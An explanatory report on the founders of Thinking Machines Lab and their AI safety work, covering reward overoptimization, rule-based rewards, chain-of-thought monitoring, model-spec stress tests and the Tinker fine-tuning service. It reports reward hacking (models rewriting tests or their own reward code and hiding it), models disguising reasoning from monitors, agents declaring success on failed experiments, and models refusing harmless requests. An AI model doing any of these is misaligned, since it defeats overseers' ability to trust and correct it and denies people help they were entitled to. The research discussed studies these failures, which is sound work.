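# The leaders of Thinking Machines Lab and their record on AI safety

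## The founders' work on AI safety before the lab, to February 2025

Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched the American artificial intelligence company Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025. She became chief executive, John Schulman chief scientist and Barret Zoph chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup*. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 employees at the launch, including Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice president. Murati, Schulman, Zoph and Weng had all left OpenAI between August and November 2024.

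OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, builds large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next fragment of text across much of the web. In May 2024, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman explained that the resulting model can take on almost any persona found on the web. Further training, called post-training, is meant to make the model follow instructions and behave as its developer intends.

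The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make it more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates what people want, which leaves room for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers intended. A standard example is a coding model that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

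Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this reasoning, which is called the chain of thought. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour. If a developer releases a model's parameters as open weights, anyone can download, run and alter them, including by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall them.

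### John Schulman

Schulman joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015, shortly after his doctorate at Berkeley, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). In 2017 he was first author of the paper on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update close to the previous version of the model. OpenAI used PPO in its early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Schulman later led the creation of ChatGPT.

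One of his papers bears directly on reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a developer can push a model towards a high reward-model score before its answers get worse. Using people would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, the "gold" reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

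They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model untouched: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To put the amount of optimization on a scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the optimized answers from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it follows from n alone:

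KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R for best-of-n fitted a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain wears away. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain in true quality is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8, and is zero at d = 10. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

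The constants only illustrate the arithmetic. A distance of 5 would mean choosing the best of roughly 200 billion answers, whereas Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the bracket.

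Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and so did those trained on more preference data, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues thought this finding could depend on their settings.

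The study has two limits that matter for safety. It used a gold model in place of a person, so it leaves out the gap between what raters mark and what they actually want. It also leaves out deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because the language models were too weak for it. Gao and colleagues thought stronger systems might one day manage it, and warned that the curves could then stop holding.

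*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes reward hacking as "a long-standing concern in AI alignment". How readily it appears seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems, reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. Hacking learned through fine-tuning generalized across problems much more easily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 family.

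Schulman discussed policy most fully in the May 2024 interview. Patel asked what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most work, arrived within a year or so. Schulman did not expect it that soon, but said two or three years was possible. If it did come early, he said, developers might want to slow down training and deployment until they were confident they could handle it safely. They could hold off on training a smarter version, isolate the system during training, or limit the scale of its release. He said the larger developers would need to agree on limits, because otherwise rivals racing to stay ahead might compromise on safety. He thought such an agreement was feasible because few organizations have the capital to train the largest models, but he was unsure how long it would hold.

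Patel then pressed him on what the companies would be waiting for. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman replied. He preferred that developers avoid the need for a pause by releasing a series of slightly better models, checking that safety improved along with capability at each step, and slowing down if things looked frightening. If capability jumped suddenly, he wanted tests in simulated conditions harsher than real use, close monitoring after release, and several independent layers of defence.

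He said the RLHF of the day "does feel very safe", because it trains a chatbot only to produce a message that people will approve of. He was less confident about models that carry out long sequences of actions with tools, especially on open-ended assignments such as making money. He also doubted that the methods of the time would be enough for high-stakes uses. His concern about long tasks with tools has held up better than his reassurance about chatbots, since those tasks give a model the most room to game its reward.

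Schulman's post changed later that month, after OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on the long-term dangers of superhuman AI. The team's two leaders had already left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that it had been struggling for computing resources. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that the work would continue under the research unit and Schulman. OpenAI's announcement of a new Safety and Security Committee listed Schulman as Head of Alignment Science and Weng as Head of Safety Systems.

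Schulman held the title for under three months. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, citing a "desire to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and to return to hands-on technical work. Unlike Leike, he said he was not leaving for lack of support (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic*, 2024). He stayed at Anthropic for about five months. On 6 February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that he was joining Murati's company, which did not yet have a public name.

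### Lilian Weng

Weng spent seven years at OpenAI and began in robotics, where she led the team whose robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. She moved to applied research in 2021 and set up the Safety Systems team after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Growthyweb's *OpenAI Faces Another Departure in Its Safety Leadership* (2024), a blog post. When she left on 15 November 2024, the team had more than 80 members and she had been vice president of research and safety since August, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*.

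*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which Weng and Schulman co-authored, addresses a practical fault in RLHF. If instructions to raters are vague, the raters fall back on their own habits, and the model learns those. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting such a fault usually means collecting new labels. The paper's method replaces much of the human labelling with written rules.

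The method starts with simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology", "it declines the request" or "it judges the user". Rules define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. A request for help with a crime calls for a brief refusal without a lecture, while a request to classify a hateful text calls for compliance. A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The system adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model that measures only helpfulness. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

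They compared three versions of a large model. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which version had written them:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

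The model trained with rules had the best combined score, which gives equal weight to avoiding harm and avoiding needless refusals. A developer more worried about harm could prefer the model trained with human labels, which produced no unsafe answers in the same test. That model also looked safer on 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of chats, where an outside classifier, Llama Guard, flagged 1.2% of its answers, compared with 4.8% for the rule-trained model. The rule-based method lets developers control which requests a model refuses and adjust this with little work when their policy changes.

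It also relies heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest 44%. Weng wrote about this kind of weakness in an essay published on her blog, Lil'Log, on 28 November 2024, less than two weeks after her last day at OpenAI.

*Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews other people's research. Weng distinguishes three rewards: what the designers want, what human raters approve in limited time, and what the reward model predicts those raters would approve. She argues that errors can enter at each step and that training optimizes only the last reward. For one gap between these rewards, she cites the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues. For another, she cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right, which raised the raters'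 error rate. Replacing the raters with language models introduces other biases, such as favoring the first answer or the grader's own writing.

She worries most that the problem grows with capability. A weak system may never find the flaw in a badly designed reward, so its developers see nothing wrong. She cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems tended to earn higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. Hacking can also spread from one task to another. In work by Denison and colleagues, a model trained on easy forms of gaming, such as flattery, sometimes later rewrote its own reward code. It both rewrote the code and hid the change in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts.

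Weng called it "pretty concerning" that models tamper with unit tests and echo a user's opinions, and thought such behaviour was likely to be a major obstacle to deploying more autonomous AI. She could list only a few remedies. One is to look for behaviour that departs from a trusted model's, but none of the detectors in the study she cites worked much better than chance across all the test environments. She asked for more research on mitigation, especially for RLHF.

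### Mira Murati and Barret Zoph

Murati was involved in safety as an executive. When OpenAI's board made her interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, it wrote that she already led the company's research, product and safety functions, which would put Weng's team under her. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, she had told Time magazine that it was not too early for governments to step in and that companies such as OpenAI needed outside input, including from regulators. She left OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted to "create the time and space ...", a reason unrelated to safety.

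Zoph came to OpenAI from Google Brain, where he worked on using neural networks to design other networks and on very large models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. At OpenAI he became a vice president of research. When he left in September 2024, he posted that he had helped build the post-training team from scratch with Schulman and others.

"Safety-minded" therefore fits some of the four better than others. Weng ran a safety organization and wrote about the field's hardest technical problem. Schulman studied the same problem and changed employers to spend more time on alignment. Murati oversaw safety work and argued for regulation, but she did not co-author the research described here. Zoph researched capabilities and post-training. Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so his expertise is relevant to safety, but they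 equally use it to make models more useful and easier to sell.

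## The lab's structure, safety promises and first research in 2025

Murati started the lab with Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz as co-founders, according to Contrary Research's company profile, *Thinking Machines Lab*. All six had worked at OpenAI, where Tulloch and Metz worked on infrastructure for training large models and systems for evaluating them.

Weng's duties at the lab are harder to establish. Contrary Research describes her as a vice president of research focused on safety, but that was her job at OpenAI. Goldman identified her only by her former post, and Axios did not mention her. The lab named nobody as responsible for safety in its statement of its safety aims. Given her background, she may well have worked on safety there, but none of these sources shows that she led that work.

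### Control of the company

The lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter. Its directors must weigh that purpose against the shareholders' profits, which gives them some legal protection if they delay a lucrative product for safety reasons. They are not obliged to delay it, because they decide how to balance the two. Outsiders have little power to enforce the purpose. In Delaware, for example, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it.

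Murati's vote on the board carries enough weight to give her a majority. She could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release, or release one over their objections, so the arrangement protects safety only as far as her judgement does. Founding shareholders also have 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. In July 2025 the lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

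### The safety promises

In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab called its approach to safety "empirical and iterative", meaning it would combine research done in advance with careful testing in real use. It promised three things.

The lab promised to prevent misuse of its released models "while maximizing users' freedom". These aims conflict whenever a request could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. To show it had kept this promise, the lab would need to publish how often its models help with dangerous requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. For open-weight models, it would also need to test altered copies, because users can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. The lab released no model of its own in 2025, so nobody could yet check this promise.

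The lab promised to share with the industry "best practices and recipes" for building safe systems. A recipe is useful if another developer can follow it, so keeping this promise would require publishing the training data or the way to produce it, the settings, and the results, including failures.

The lab also promised to speed up outside research on alignment by sharing code, datasets and model specs, which are a developer's written descriptions of how its models should behave. This is the easiest promise to check, because each item is either public or not, but the lab didn't say how much it would share or by when. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on launch day that the lab planned to release code and other technical material from its work on preventing harmful output. Axios noted that this openness did not necessarily extend to the lab's models.

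The lab did not commit to outside audits or name any level of capability at which it would stop and reassess. It expected to gain "valuable insights that will extend to future, more capable systems" from red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully) and from monitoring after release. This is close to the gradual approach Schulman described to Patel in 2024. Lessons from weaker models might not carry over after a sudden jump in capability.

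The lab also said in the statement that "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems", it wanted to build systems that work with people and handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Axios described Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, also founded by former OpenAI executives, as more single-minded about creating AI more powerful than humans. The lab presented collaboration as a way to make AI useful to more people, separately from its safety promises, though working alongside a person could also make a system safer because the person can notice and correct mistakes. The word "solely" leaves room for autonomous systems, and the lab said in the same statement that it was building models at the frontier in science and programming.

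### Tinker

The lab announced its first product on 1 October 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. Tinker is a hosted service for fine-tuning open-weight models. From the description that Thinking Machines Lab gave, a training run works like this:

1. The user chooses a model. The first selection ranged from small models to Qwen-235B-A22B, a large Chinese one, and switching between them takes a change to a single line of Python code.
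2. The user supplies the training data and writes the training algorithm.
3. The user's program sends commands to the lab. One command, "forward_backward", runs the model on some examples and works out how to adjust its parameters. Another, "sample", makes the model write text, which the user's program can then score.
4. The lab's computers carry out the commands. The lab schedules the work, allocates the chips and recovers from hardware failures.

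Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. This lets many customers share the same hardware, which lowers the cost.

The user therefore decides what behaviour to train, and could train a model to comply with requests that its developer taught it to refuse. Because the lab runs the computation, it could see what users are doing and stop them.

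The service opened as a private beta, free at first. Researchers and developers joined a waitlist, and organizations could contact the lab directly. This let the lab choose whom to admit, but its announcement described no criteria for vetting applicants and no checks for misuse.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) are more specific, but they date from 10 January 2026 and so do not show which rules applied in October. They give the lab "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use, by automated or manual review, and to suspend an account immediately for a violation. They forbid fraud, malicious code, and uses that break the law or promote violence. They do not specifically mention biological or chemical weapons, or training a model to stop refusing requests, but a broad clause covers anything the lab considers harmful.

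The terms also allow customers to download certain open models, along with their own modifications, if the lab permits it. This does not cover the lab's own models unless it agrees in writing. After a download, the lab can no longer see how the customer uses the model, so any check has to come first. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the lab later argued for publishing its own weights, and part of its argument was staged release, which widens access step by step.

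Tinker helped outside safety research early on. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used it for reinforcement learning on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. The other early users the lab named were university groups working on mathematical proofs, chemistry and reinforcement learning. The lab also released the Tinker Cookbook, an open-source library of general post-training methods. This counts towards its promise to share code, though the library is not specifically for alignment.

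### Reading a model's reasoning

On 1 May 2025 Weng published *Why We Think* on her blog. The essay reviews how to make good use of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question, and why this "thinking time" helps. She thanked Schulman for extensive feedback and "direct edits".

A chain of thought can improve a model's answers without accurately describing how the model reached them. Accuracy matters for safety because overseers may want to read the reasoning for signs of bad intent. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should invest in this kind of monitoring and try to preserve it. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations. The paper lists Schulman, who was not an author, as one of four expert endorsers, with Samuel Bowman, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

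Part of the argument rests on the design of transformers, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer cannot go back to an earlier one unless the model writes something down and then reads it. Any long enough sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the written text. If the most dangerous actions, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require long planning, some of that planning should appear in the chain of thought.

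The usual method of training reasoning models also helps. It rewards only the final answer, so it puts less pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Models often write such statements even on tasks they could complete without writing anything down, but Korbak and colleagues considered this habit less dependable than the need to write out reasoning on hard tasks.

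The paper describes several limits. Even on a hard task, a model could write down harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Future models might detect that someone is reading their reasoning and disguise it. Schulman had co-authored *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Korbak and colleagues cite as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

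They also warned that developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Much more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift from readable English, and new designs could let models reason in internal numbers instead of words. Developers could also damage the chain of thought by training on it directly, for instance by rewarding valid steps or penalizing offensive language, because a model might then learn to write what its trainers like to see. Rewarding individual reasoning steps is called process supervision, and Schulman co-authored one of the main papers on it, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Korbak and colleagues thought process supervision might make models reason more safely, and that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

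They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Schulman's endorsement did not bind the lab to any of this, but readers can reasonably judge the lab's later models by these recommendations.

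Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) described efficient measurement as still an open problem and proposed efficient ways to approximate two parts of monitorability, legibility and coverage. Some researchers doubt the premise of such monitoring. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic, thought it unlikely that reinforcement learning encourages models to report their reasoning faithfully, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). His doubt applies most to easy tasks. It would not undermine the argument from the transformer's design, but that argument shows only that information passes through the text, not that people can understand it.

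### Stress-testing model specs

Schulman's other alignment paper of 2025 examined model specs, the documents that set out how models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) came out in October. Schulman was the fourth of its five authors and the only one from Thinking Machines Lab; the others worked at Anthropic, in its fellowship programme or at Constellation. The team suspected that model specs contain contradictions and gaps, and that models would disagree most where the spec gave them the least guidance.

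The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve its IT costs, with no caveats. They added versions of each request with a more opinionated user, which made the choice harder. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and they identified a varied subset of 300,000.

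Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and each answer received a score for both values. The disagreement D on a request x among a group of models M is:

D(x, M) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the group's scores on the two values. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when D reached 1.5. For instance, D would be at least 1.5 if six models scored 6 on a value and the other six scored 3. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

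Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things, so the more informative comparison used five OpenAI models, which all follow the same published spec. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. Answers they found non-compliant or ambiguous counted as failures.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
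|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the fault may lie in the spec, and the researchers found cases where it did. Under OpenAI's spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm. For some requests with both dangerous and legitimate uses, a model would break one of these rules whether it helped or refused. In other cases the spec was too loose. All five models passed when they declined to explain how to build a gun from household items, although some suggested safer means of self-defence and others offered no alternative.

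The percentages are less reliable than the examples because they depend heavily on the AI judges. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. One disputed answer was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 judged it compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because it omitted well-established science. In the OpenAI scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues consider such disputes useful because they point to passages that a spec's writers should clarify.

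The comparisons also exposed mistakes in individual models. Some larger models refused a harmless request for code using "unsafe", a normal feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller ones answered it. When an undecided voter asked for a one-sided recommendation, Grok 4 said to vote for Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 chose Joe Biden.

A developer could use the same method to find weak passages in its own spec before training a model on it. Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenAI's spec because no other detailed spec was public. Thinking Machines Lab therefore had not yet published a detailed spec in October 2025, although this was one of the three things it had promised to share with alignment researchers.

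## Departures and the remaining leaders' stated aims, October 2025 to September 2026

Andrew Tulloch was the first of the six co-founders to leave, joining Meta in October 2025, the month the paper on model specs came out. Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Insider's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab quietly hired a legendary coder*.

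On 14 January 2026 Murati announced on X that the company had parted ways with Zoph, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. Chintala is a co-creator of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring Zoph, his fellow co-founder Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). Schoenholz had been on the lab's founding team.

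The two companies explained Zoph's exit differently. Murati told staff that the lab had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a report in the technology publication Core Memory cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told her staff in a memo that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo wrote that OpenAI did "not share these concerns" about his conduct. She also said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks.

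Both accounts of the timing could be true, since Zoph may have been talking to OpenAI for weeks before the lab dismissed him. The accounts differ on whether he did anything wrong, and nobody has publicly established that he did, or what the alleged conduct was. Neither Zoph nor the two companies responded on the record to Kahn and Goldman. Zoph left OpenAI again in June 2026.

At least two more researchers were reportedly leaving the lab by 15 January. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The same person described some frustration over unclear product plans, which the lab had since resolved. Kahn and Goldman thought a shortage of computing power might also have contributed. None of these explanations involves a disagreement about safety.

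Weng announced her departure on 27 July 2026. She cited her health and said she wanted her next role to have clearer limits and not be a co-founder role, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed her return by 29 July. She was to lead a team supporting work across OpenAI's research, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next.

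Only Murati and Schulman remain of the six co-founders. Huxiu, citing a count by Business Insider, reported that 13 of the 42 founding staff had left. Murati is chief executive, and Chintala has been chief technology officer since January. Schulman was still chief scientist on 11 September 2026, when Patel (2026) introduced him by that title in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

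It is unclear who leads safety. The lab has never published a list of its co-founders' duties, according to Huxiu, and neither Huxiu nor Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) named a successor when Weng left. She was the only co-founder who had built and run a large safety team. Axios noted that frequent departures can interrupt research that depends on trust and shared experience. The risk is greater for safety work at a lab whose promises are voluntary and general, because such promises depend heavily on the people who carry them out.

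### Weng on recursive self-improvement

On 4 July, three weeks before she left, Weng published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), which described how she expected recursive self-improvement to begin. The essay appeared on her personal blog, so it does not necessarily reflect the lab's plans.

Weng expects the early gains to come from the harness, the software around a model that controls how it plans, uses tools, stores notes and checks its results. She doubts that the process will start with a model rewriting its own parameters. She reviews the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own harness while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming test.

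An earlier system, the Self-Taught Optimizer by Zelikman and colleagues, shows the recursion in its simplest form. It starts with an "improver", a program that takes a solution to some task and uses a language model M to write a better one. The researchers rate an improver I by its average results across many tasks, written û(I). They then have the improver work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁; M)

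Each version writes the next one with the goal of raising û. Average results rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that a recursive design works only if the model is already good enough to improve the machinery.

The safety problem lies in û. The loop optimizes whatever score it receives, so it is vulnerable to the reward hacking that Weng reviewed in 2024. If the agent can also edit the code that scores it or limits its permissions, it could raise its score without improving.

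Weng therefore wants the evaluator and the permission controls to sit outside the loop, where the agent cannot change them. She also wants tests the agent has not seen, audits of its actions, and human review at important decisions. Self-Harness, a recent system, uses one of these safeguards. It lets a model propose changes to its own harness but accepts a change only if results do not get worse on either the familiar tasks or a separate set. Weng still worries that letting a program edit the system it runs on breaks the boundaries that keep such systems secure.

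She also doubts that AI can yet judge its own research. She describes an experiment in which Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents try to turn research ideas into papers with little help. Human experts selected four ideas, and only one became a finished paper. When the work got difficult, the agents tended to drift towards a simpler method than the one proposed, and they declared success on noisy or failed experiments. In a self-improvement loop, such errors could pass into the next system unless someone caught them.

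Weng wrote, "Humans should move up the stack," meaning that they should oversee the work at a higher level and step in when it matters. She left open how much of that oversight could be automated. This question is difficult for anyone building such a loop, because every human review slows it down and speed is much of its appeal.

### Murati on checks and balances

In a Bloomberg interview on 4 June 2026, Murati argued that people pay too much attention to the character of AI leaders and too little to the institutions around them. She said that well-meaning people make mistakes and misjudge the consequences of their decisions, so the structure of governance "should not hinge on one person" (transcript in *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, 2026). In *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, Dina (2026) summarized her complaint as too few structural checks.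 According to *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026), Murati avoided saying whether she still trusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and played down the departures from her lab.

Murati's vote gives her a majority on her company's board, so its governance depends on one person, the kind of arrangement she warned against.

As a remedy, she wanted people to have the tools and information to decide for themselves whether a system is safe, rather than have an authority give it a "stamp of approval". She gave this as part of the reason for her lab's relatively open approach. Better information helps customers choose or adapt a model, but it does not help bystanders harmed by someone else's model or give anyone the power to stop a lab from releasing a dangerous one. In 2023 she had put more weight on regulators.

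The interviewer also asked about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Murati said the board had asked her for feedback beforehand, and that she stood by what she told it. She accepted the interim post, then realized the decision could destroy the company and acted to restore stability. She said OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded without her intervention. She would have asked more about the transition plan, because the board turned out not to have one.

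According to the interviewer, former board member Helen Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which side would win without realizing that the outcome depended on her.

The episode supports Murati's emphasis on institutions, but shows how hard they are to design. OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove Altman as chief executive, yet he was back within days. Formal power was not enough without a plan and staff support. When Murati resigned in September 2024, OpenAI was preparing to remove its for-profit arm from the control of the nonprofit's board, according to Fortune (2024).

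### The case for AI that people can customize

Thinking Machines gave its fullest account of its aims in July 2026, in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which describes the lab's mission as building "AI that extends human will and judgment".

The argument starts from the knowledge people use at work. A chef or a shopkeeper knows many things that nobody has written down, that apply to one place and that change with each day's results. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because they cannot gather such scattered knowledge, however intelligent they are. The lab thinks a single AI model trained in one place faces the same difficulty. It accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden, but it argues that most other work is different.

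The lab concludes that organizations should be able to train a model's parameters on their own knowledge, and keep doing so as that knowledge changes. Tinker, its fine-tuning service, is meant for this. The lab also concludes that people should be able to guide a model while it works. It thinks people can convey too little of what they know by typing into a text box and then waiting a long time, so it is developing what it calls interaction models. These take in sound, video and text continuously, in 200-millisecond slices, and can notice an interruption or respond while someone is still speaking.

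The lab makes a similar argument about values. A few companies decide how the most widely used models behave, and each uses its current model to help train the next, which passes the same traits on to everyone. Anyone who took control of one of these companies would gain a great deal of power. The lab prefers "decentralized alignment", in which different owners shape many models that compete with and learn from one another. It wants owners to train their values into the parameters because it thinks instructions in a prompt change a model only superficially. The lab adds that if a prompt could change a model's core behaviour, attackers could use prompts to change it too.

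Decentralization would make it less likely that one company's mistake affects everyone, but it offers less reassurance about misuse. If one dangerous model is enough to help someone carry out a devastating attack, the good behaviour of the others may not help. The lab acknowledges that the power to shape a model is also "the power to shape it for ill". In its statement, it promises research into models that are safer and still belong to their users, but gives no method.

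A different objection to the economic case is that many customers may prefer to pay for full automation. The lab agrees that machines should do whatever they can do reliably on their own, but argues that a company that hands everything over to them stops producing the expertise that sets it apart from its competitors. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production lines so that workers would keep the skills needed to teach the machines.

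This answer is strongest for companies that compete on unusual skill. A company processing routine invoices may not care about doing it distinctively, and will probably choose the cheapest reliable service. Even where expertise matters, a company saves on wages immediately but may not see the loss of skill for years.

The lab's own products could also speed up automation. If an employer fine-tuned a model on a shopkeeper's decisions and let it watch and listen to the shop, the model might pick up much of the local knowledge that, according to the argument, people would supply. Even if this knowledge keeps changing, as the lab would reply, the model could learn from the same sales and complaints as the shopkeeper. Hayek's argument was about planners far from the work, so it does not settle whether AI placed close to the work would still need people.

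Drawing on Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), the lab also warns that governments and companies that no longer need people's work would lose their incentive to care about people's needs. This gives society a reason to keep people involved, but it gives an individual company much less reason, because the company keeps the savings from automating and bears only a small part of the social harm. Taxes or regulation could change companies' incentives, but the lab proposes neither. It relies on making collaboration worth buying, and it also has a commercial interest in promoting collaboration.

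Murati admitted in June that the more autonomous path is "quite a fast way of advancing AI systems". If that path stays faster, the lab will have to offer customers enough extra value to make up for its own slower progress.

### Schulman on the limits to self-improvement

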